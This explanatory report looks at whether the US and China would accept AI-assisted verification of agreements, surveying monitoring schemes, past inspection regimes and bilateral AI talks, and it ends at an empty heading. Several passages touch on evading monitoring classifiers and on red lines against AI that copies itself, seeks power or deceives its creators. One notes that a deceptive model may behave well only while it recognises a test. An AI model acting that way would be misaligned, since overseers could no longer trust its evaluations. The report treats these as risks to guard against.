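# Would the United States and China Accept AI-Enabled Verification of Agreements?

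## What AI-enabled verification is, and which inspections the two states already accept

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have verified arms control treaties for decades with satellites, seismometers, radiation detectors and visiting inspectors. In AI-enabled verification, an AI system does part of this work by collecting, reading or judging the evidence. Whether the United States and China would accept such checking from each other depends on what the AI does, where it runs and who controls it.

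AI-enabled verification means using AI to help verify an agreement on any subject, including missiles and biological weapons. People often confuse it with verifying agreements about AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre can verify an agreement about AI without using any, while software that scans satellite photographs for new missile silos uses AI to verify an agreement about something else. A government could accept one of these methods and refuse the other.

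Most of the research concerns agreements about AI. Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying such agreements to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Two longer surveys of methods followed, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Only a small part of each survey covers checking done by AI.

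### How a check works

In a check, an inspector examines a state, called the host. The check starts with a declaration. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, anyone who owns or uses thousands of high-end AI chips would report which clusters they have and what they ran on them. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place and followed the rules, and that the host did not run secret jobs on known clusters or leave any clusters unreported.

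Evidence can come from satellite images, which may reveal an unreported data centre, from power meters, which show how hard the chips worked, and from chip logs, which record which programs ran. An inspector with training records can also rerun a random stretch of the training and check whether the result matches. Baker and colleagues sort the main sources into six "layers": security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement. In 2025 they judged that the last three, which rely on people, needed the least preparation, and that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until much more research was done.

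Next, a person or a computer program compares the evidence with the declaration. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The host declares 4.5 million for one training run and 2.5 million for serving customers, and the inspector confirms both. If the agreement forbids undeclared runs of more than 3 million chip-hours, the unexplained 0.2 million is too small to hide one. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting and note that honest developers often repeat operations to save memory, so the chips may do 50% more work than the declaration implies.

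Arithmetic of this kind hardly needs AI. AI becomes useful when there is too much material for people to read, or when applying a rule requires interpreting the material, for example to determine whether anyone used a model to plan a cyberattack. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya on agreements about AI, describes a prototype by the researchers Hausenloy and Li. The prototype uses the AI model Claude to classify whether a cluster's chips were training a model or running one, based on the cluster's power, memory and temperature data. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that the verdict is based on.

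People then decide how to respond to a mismatch, and this may be the hardest step because, as Cankaya notes, an attempt to cheat, a software fault and a stray bit flip can all look alike. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigation to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. No AI system settles how far a government should escalate.

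### Where the AI sits

The United States and China can each use AI to analyze what they collect through national technical means, without the other's permission. These means are the satellites, radar, seismic sensors and signals monitoring that check a rival without entering its territory. The term does not cover human spies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, builds on this. It would have Washington and Beijing each run an independent verification effort, and would supply both with declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The draft takes its precedent from nuclear verification, where intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment and prompted its demand for a special inspection in North Korea.

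Since the collection needs no consent, a state can "accept" it only in a limited sense. It might promise not to interfere with the other state's sensors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It might also agree to respond to an accusation of cheating based on an AI's analysis of the evidence. That would be a real concession, because the accused state cannot examine the software that produced the analysis.

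**One state's AI could run inside the other's facilities.** Scher and Thiergart give the clearest example, for an agreement about AI. Country X builds a classifier, a program that sorts text into "permitted" and "not permitted". Country Y must run it on everything that goes into and comes out of its AI models. Only the label is sent back to X, and a sealed-off multinational committee could look at whatever the classifier flags. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the classifier would cost less than a tenth as much to run as the models themselves. It could miss many violating queries and still work, since a serious violation would take many queries and catching one is enough. The difficulty is proving that Y sends all of its traffic through the classifier.

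This arrangement is much harder to accept. X would hide the classifier's workings from Y so that Y could not learn to evade it. Y would therefore have to run a foreign program it cannot read on some of its most sensitive data, and rely entirely on the narrow output channel to protect that data.

With a **shared AI examiner**, both governments approve one AI system that processes confidential data and reports only an agreed answer. Scher and Thiergart imagine a jointly built "Evaluations Bot" that would test each country's models in a data centre both trust. In late 2024 they thought AI could do this general kind of work in one to four years, if models became harder to trick. To accept such a system, the two governments would have to agree on its design, the question and the permitted answers, and then treat a "yes" or "no" as good enough evidence to act on.

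### How two rivals can trust one instrument

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long before AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and parts of the two missiles looked very similar from the outside. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents the detector as a model of a measurement that experts can independently confirm.

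A more delicate case is a box that measures a warhead and lights a green lamp if the plutonium inside exceeds an agreed amount. The host fears that the box will reveal the warhead's design, so it wants assurance that the equipment reveals nothing beyond what was agreed. This is called certification. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the lamp and wants authentication, the assurance that the equipment is genuine and reports accurately. Both sides want to be the last to open the box in private, but only one side can.

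MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed that the two sides design the measuring equipment together. The host certifies several identical copies, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and another to take home and take apart. If the host has doctored two copies out of ten, there is a one-in-five chance that a doctored copy is used for the measurement, and the same chance that one ends up in the inspector's laboratory. Testing the equipment on site is no substitute for taking a copy apart, because the equipment could contain what Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warned of as a "hidden switch", a feature that makes it behave properly in tests and give altered results in use.

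Both works recommend equipment that is simple, modular and open to inspection. A large AI model is none of these, even when all its weights are public, so a rival's system could mislead. But a model can answer questions that no lamp could.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general idea of using a model as a go-between. It starts with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" or "second". Cryptography already solves that puzzle, but it cannot yet handle untidy material such as a company's whole code base. For that, the paper proposes an audit in which a regulator and a business agree in advance on the model and the question, such as whether the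 business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the code and can output only "YES" or "NO". The paper does not discuss treaties, but if an inspecting state takes the regulator's place and a host's data centre takes the company's, the result is the shared examiner.

The scheme has three requirements. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must flow only along a fixed path that both parties can verify, and the model must be competent and trustworthy. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. In their trial, a Google model of the time, asked whether colourings of small networks were valid, was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to current performance. A more lasting weakness is that the scheme lacks the mathematical proof behind cryptography, and the researchers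 conceded that its guarantees are weaker as a result.

Duddu and He (2026) built a working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Their model runs in a sealed region of a chip that outside software cannot read, and the chip signs a statement of which code it ran. Because a sealed model can still leak secrets through its answers, they trained it to withhold sensitive details and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that still contains them. The design assumes that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Two hospitals might well do so, but China has much less reason to trust an American firm.

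Cankaya proposes a design meant to work without a shared chip. The host's data centre would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and no answer would leave the building unless their outputs matched. The design has not been built, and Cankaya published it partly to invite people to find faults in it.

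### The inspections both states already allow

The fullest record of inspection without AI comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with both countries as parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its own inspectors to declared sites. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that they are subject to inspection once their declared chemical activity passes set quantities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* (2006), BIS hosts and escorts the inspectors. The OPCW (2019) also verified the destruction of 248 tonnes of chemical weapons at three American facilities in 2018.

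China had received 467 OPCW inspections by the end of 2016. Of these, 107 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there in 1945, at more than 120 locations according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most of the rest were inspections of industrial sites, the kind that inspections of commercial data centres would most resemble.

US law allows the president to refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on national security grounds, and the Senate approved the convention on condition that no sample leave the country for analysis. A shared examiner that keeps all data inside the host's building would fit that condition fairly well. The convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to any site in another. No state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, so these inspections have not tested whether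 either government would open an undeclared site.

The United States and China have given narrower consent to nuclear safeguards. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA combines accounting for declared material with on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the two countries are not obliged to accept any of these measures. Both have volunteered civilian facilities, from which the agency may choose, but exclude their weapons programmes. The United States has gone further in treaties with Moscow, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases. China has never joined such a nuclear treaty.

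The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Both host stations of the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, but on-site inspections would begin only once the treaty is in force. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, and named espionage and human intelligence as examples. National technical means, such as satellites, do not include human spying, so the declaration does not settle whether China would accept AI that analyzes satellite images.

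The Biological Weapons Convention, which binds both states, has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. China has continued to call for a binding protocol. President Trump proposed in 2025 to verify the convention with AI, but it still had no human inspectors for an AI system to assist.

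## What the two governments have said and agreed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have held several rounds of talks on AI and made a few commitments. Nearly all of these concern the risks of AI, and none of the published wording includes a way to check whether the other side is complying. The only official proposal to use AI for verification came from President Trump in 2025 and concerned biological weapons.

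Most of the public record comes from readouts, the summaries each government writes of a meeting. Each government chooses what to include, so a commitment that appears in both readouts is better supported than one that appears in only one.

### Geneva, May 2024

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.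 Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, which would have to consent to any inspection of military AI.

The US readout described the discussion as "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, left out the complaint about misuse but said China had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry, an objection the US readout omitted. Keaten and Chan reported both complaints for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

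The two sides also differed over who should set the rules. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), carried on the Chinese government's website, describes China as supporting a global framework for AI with the United Nations as "the main channel". The American statement referred more loosely to building a global consensus on safe and trustworthy systems. This difference would matter for verification because having a UN body's own inspectors check compliance is very different from having two rivals check each other.

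The talks produced no joint statement. Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no material outcome, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the official talks modest. Neither readout mentions inspection, monitoring or data exchange.

A second round seemed likely for a while. When the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing in late August 2024, the Chinese press release pointed to another AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second dialogue did not take place before Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the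 change of administration. In September 2026, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi made their most specific commitment on AI at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), they agreed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

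The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China first did so in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Sullivan called the agreement an important first step in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. At the same meeting, Xi criticised American export controls as "small yard, high fences".

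An outsider could hardly check the Lima statement's commitment about AI. Inspectors under the missile treaties had objects to count, but this commitment concerns how a command system works. A satellite cannot photograph the step at which an officer approves a launch. A visiting inspector could watch an exercise, but the host could install different software the next day.

The term "human control" is also vague. A program might detect incoming missiles, recommend a strike and give an officer 90 seconds to approve it. The officer makes the decision but has almost no time to question the program's warning. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether this violates a commitment to human control.

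In principle, a shared AI examiner could read the command software and report only whether it allows a launch without human approval. But it would need access to some of the most secret code either state has, and an inspector would still have to establish that the missiles run that code and no other. Nuclear command is therefore one of the last areas where either government is likely to accept such a system.

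The Lima commitment may have been possible partly because it needs little checking. Neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. Limits on training powerful AI models would be different, because a state that secretly broke them could gain an advantage. The commitment is therefore little evidence of what checking the two governments would accept for such limits.

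### Trump's proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the United Nations would play a constructive role, and presented the system as an early example of the good that AI could do.

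The proposal is the most direct evidence that either government wants AI to check compliance with an agreement. The convention has nothing to do with AI, so this would be AI-enabled verification in the full sense. A US president made the proposal, although in 2001 the United States rejected the last serious attempt to add inspections to the convention.

Trump did not explain what the system would read, who would run it or whether American laboratories would be open to it. Those details determine how much he was asking other states to accept. The United States could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme without anyone's consent, but China would have to agree to a great deal before a system could read laboratory records there. The phrase "everyone can trust" suggests a system that several governments build or at least approve together,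 since China would be unlikely to trust one that Washington designed and ran alone.

A shared examiner would answer the American objection of 2001 that checks would expose secrets, since it could read sensitive files without passing them on. The objection that checks would miss cheats is harder to answer, because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a government with a secret programme would not give the examiner its records. AI can read declared material faster and more thoroughly than people, but someone would still have to find any undeclared laboratories.

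China has long wanted a binding protocol, but that does not necessarily make it receptive to an effort led by Washington. Negotiating a protocol would give China a say in the rules, the choice of inspectors and the handling of accusations, which a US-led effort would not guarantee. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not mention the proposal or biological weapons in its English accounts of the Trump-Xi summits in September and November 2026. The AI dialogue that the two governments set up that year has a different purpose, and its published terms treat AI as a subject of discussion and give it no role in verification.

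### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Official talks on AI resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Geneva talks were worthwhile simply because the two sides could discuss such a sensitive subject calmly.

The first session took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. AI had moved from security officials and diplomats to tariff negotiators.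 The negotiators have closer access to both leaders than the Geneva delegations did, but they are now discussing AI alongside soybeans and rare earths, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI dialogue.

The two sides had somewhat different worries. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told ThePrint that China was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In the same article, Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, expected limited results but thought that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents would be an important start. Joint monitoring would be a modest form of verification, but the governments agreed to less than that.

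Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The next exchange was due by November, and the countries would also have a channel for communicating about incidents.

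Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) closely matches this account, so both governments report the dialogue and the channel. The main difference is that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence. This hardly affects the substance, but it shows that even a short list of agreed results can include a point that only one side reports.

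*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the Foreign Ministry's one-page readout gave few details. The readout also said the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A Chinese spokesperson later called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

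The incident channel is the closest thing to a working mechanism that the two governments have agreed on. Some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

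Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American power company. Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the channel so far includes no way of testing such statements, so Washington would have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the explanation was true. If Beijing kept quiet, Washington could not accuse it of breaking the agreement, because nothing published defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one.

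The White House also quickly set limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Kratsios's position conflicts with China's position at Geneva that the United Nations should take the lead, and it makes an international inspectorate for AI very unlikely under this administration, though it does not rule out an arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported another rebuff on 2 October, a week after the summit.

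### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent went further than the September texts in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

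This is the part of the 2026 record most useful for verifying agreements about AI. If the two governments ever agreed not to release models that could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, they would need a common test for that ability. Without one, they might mean different things by "safe". But each side can describe its testing methods without letting the other test a model or see any results. Bessent was also stating what the United States expected, and in the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

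It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may have merged the session into the summit. Neither Xinhua's readout of that meeting nor the Reuters report of the interview Bessent gave when he returned mentions a session.

The accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ more than those of September. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

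Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not present this as something Trump had agreed to, and the readout mentions no guardrails. It records that the two sides agreed on an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but does not link that plan to AI.

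Bessent described a more definite result in an interview on 20 November. He said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during an operation launched by a human would break the first rule but probably not the second.

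Only the American side has described this agreement in public. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it but far more general, and does not mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The agreement would be even harder to check than the Lima statement, because it extends the same loose idea from nuclear weapons to conventional forces, where AI is already widely used and decisions are much more frequent.

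Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries, according to the same article. The declaration is not about AI, but it fits the pattern of the AI talks, in which the leaders have endorsed principles and promised more discussion without accepting obligations that another state could inspect.

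### How far official statements reveal willingness

Official statements are reasonable evidence of what a government is willing to be seen doing. Two American administrations with very different views of AI have held official talks with China on AI risks, and China took part each time despite its anger over export controls. The dialogue and the incident channel are the strongest evidence because both governments announced them in similar terms. "Minimum guardrails" and the rule on military decisions will remain weaker evidence until China describes them too.

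The two governments' silence about verification does not mean they would refuse it. Neither has publicly asked the other to accept inspection of its AI, by people or by machines, so neither has had to answer. Negotiators also tend to agree on what to forbid before they agree on how to check it, and they do much of this in private. Public positions can change quickly, too. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders dismissed on-site inspection as a cover for spying, but in 1987 they signed a missile treaty that depended on it.

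Friendly statements are just as unreliable as a sign that the two governments would accept verification. A government can easily say that AI should remain under human control when no one can test whether it does. Even Trump's proposal on biological weapons shows only that the United States would like AI to check other states. He did not say whether it would let an AI system that China had helped to design examine an American laboratory.

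Edelman, an American participant in the long-running talks on military AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that such dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. This distrust need not rule out verification, since states that trusted each other would need it less. But it suggests watching for steps that have some downside for the governments taking them. If the two governments published a definition of an AI "incident" and a deadline for reporting one, each could at least catch the other failing to report, so both would be accepting a small risk of being caught.

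## What former officials and scientists have proposed

Experts outside government have proposed more than the two governments have. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have jointly called for methods that would let one state check another's claims about AI, and two former American officials have urged the two presidents to start talks on AI arms control. These proposals concern agreements about AI, and hardly any would use AI to do the checking.

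### Kissinger and Allison on AI arms control

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who arranged Nixon's opening to China, and Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who served in the Pentagon under Clinton, made the best-known American proposal in October 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), they argued that even deadly rivals share some interests. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other to keep its warheads away from terrorists, so the two countries told each other how they guarded their own. While still racing for nuclear superiority, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. On this account, they accepted satellite surveillance before they accepted limits on their missiles.

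In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations authority own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison expected calls for a pause in AI development or a global AI regulator to fail for the same reason, because leading states would have to give up some of their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

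They saw three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies, rather than governments, are developing AI. It is advancing too fast for the decades of negotiation that arms control took. It is also digital, which matters most for verification. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that an inspector can count, and the two sides limited them where each could check what the other was doing. They argued that AI develops in people's minds and in laboratories, and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment.

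Kissinger and Allison hoped that formal negotiations would eventually produce an agency comparable to the IAEA, but they did not explain what its inspectors would look at. They wrote nothing more about verification and did not propose using AI or any other method to check compliance.

Kissinger and Allison draw too sharp a contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips, and an inspector can count chips and measure the power they draw. Kissinger and Allison came close to this point when they recommended that American rules require continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train such models. Their pessimism is more justified after training, when someone can copy a model onto other machines and use it in secret.

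Their request to the two presidents was modest. They proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he saw the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. Neither would have to reveal anything he preferred to keep secret. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise them. The presidents did meet that month and agreed to the expert talks later held in Geneva, though this does not show that the article influenced them.

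In *The National Insecurity of AI*, written after a 2024 workshop of former officials and business leaders, Allison (2024) still wanted the United States and China to explore arms control, but acknowledged that many American strategists considered such talks "a fool's errand". His example was the electronic lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Once the United States had such locks, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having them too.

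In other respects he had become more doubtful. The 2023 article called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and a year later Allison thought the differences were more significant. He reported near-unanimous agreement among American security experts that the United States must keep its lead, and assumed that Xi had the same ambition for China. He also thought Washington would have little success limiting what AI companies did unless there was a catastrophe. Allison did not discuss verification, but a government that cannot control its companies will find it hard to open them to a rival's inspectors.

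### How scientists' requests changed, from Oxford to London

The scientists' proposals come mostly from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings, where experts talk without speaking for their governments. Four computer scientists founded the series: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

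Several participants had government ties. Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned. Ed Felten of Princeton, who signed the first statement, had been a deputy technology chief in Obama's White House, and Sana Khareghani had headed the British government's AI office. Among the Chinese signatories, HongJiang Zhang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with money from the central and city governments, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). Yi Zeng worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who attended the third meeting, has led an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

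The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. In their statement, the signatories asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of leading developers (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Each government would carry out these checks in its own country. The signatories also asked governments to work together on the ability to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies, but they proposed no way for one state to confirm that another had shut a system down.

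In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists set out "red lines" that AI systems must never cross. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises them as a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. The list also covered help with building weapons of mass destruction and conducting cyberattacks, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes enforcing the red lines through domestic regulation and international collaboration.

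Red lines give a verifier something definite to look for, but some are much easier to test than others. An evaluator can give a model a copy of its own files and see whether it can install itself on a second computer. Deception is harder to test, because a model that is good at deceiving may behave well whenever it recognises a test.

### The Venice proposal

The scientists met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for research that would let states verify safety claims made by developers "and potentially other states". This was the scientists' first request for ways to check states as well as companies. Although cautiously worded, it went well beyond what they had asked for at Oxford.

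The plan starts with domestic regulators. A developer would have to submit a safety case before releasing a model whose abilities exceed a set threshold. A safety case is a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors would get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the safety case. The regulators of different countries would also agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. An international body would bring the regulators together, and could later set standards for verification.

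States would then need a way to check a developer's test results and whether it had put the promised safeguards in place, without learning its secrets. IDAIS hoped the same methods could eventually check a state's declarations of large training runs and its compliance with the shared safety rules.

Suppose China declares that a new model failed a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Washington would want to know that the test was fair, that the laboratory tested the same model it later released, and that the reported score is correct. Beijing would want to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A method that confirmed those three facts and revealed nothing else would satisfy both. The scientists did not claim to have such a method, so they wanted to fund research.

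Former officials and scientists from both countries proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, to keep the research independent. Teams from different countries would build the verification methods and try to break them. China would have little reason to trust a finished product from the United States, as with nuclear inspection equipment.

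The scientists expected verification to combine independent audits, software that logs what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted continuous automated assessment of models after release, and automatic checks that would shut down a model operating outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. An AI system could carry out the assessments and checks, so these are the closest the Venice proposals come to AI-enabled verification. But they were part of the assurance that each country would require from its own developers, and the scientists did not propose an AI examiner that two rival states would share.

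China may be least likely to accept the plan's enforcement. The scientists suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Beijing already objects to American restrictions on its AI industry and could easily see a loss of market access as another one.

### Shanghai and London

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and others discussed the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The meeting's "Shanghai Consensus" called for global red lines that states could verify. It combined the prohibitions from the Beijing meeting with the checks from the Venice meeting, but it concerned checks on AI systems and did not clearly propose using AI to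 do the checking.

Signatories at the London meeting of April 2026 warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), lists the priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on advanced models and improving how those models are evaluated. It does not mention verification between states.

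The scientists may still have been interested in verification. A criminal with a powerful hacking model threatens both the United States and China, and each can protect its own power grid without inspecting the other's laboratories. But their interests would diverge if a company in one country released a poorly protected model that criminals used in the other. The injured country would want to know what tests the company had run, and good evaluation would help answer that only if the company or its government shared the results.

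### The joint paper of November 2026

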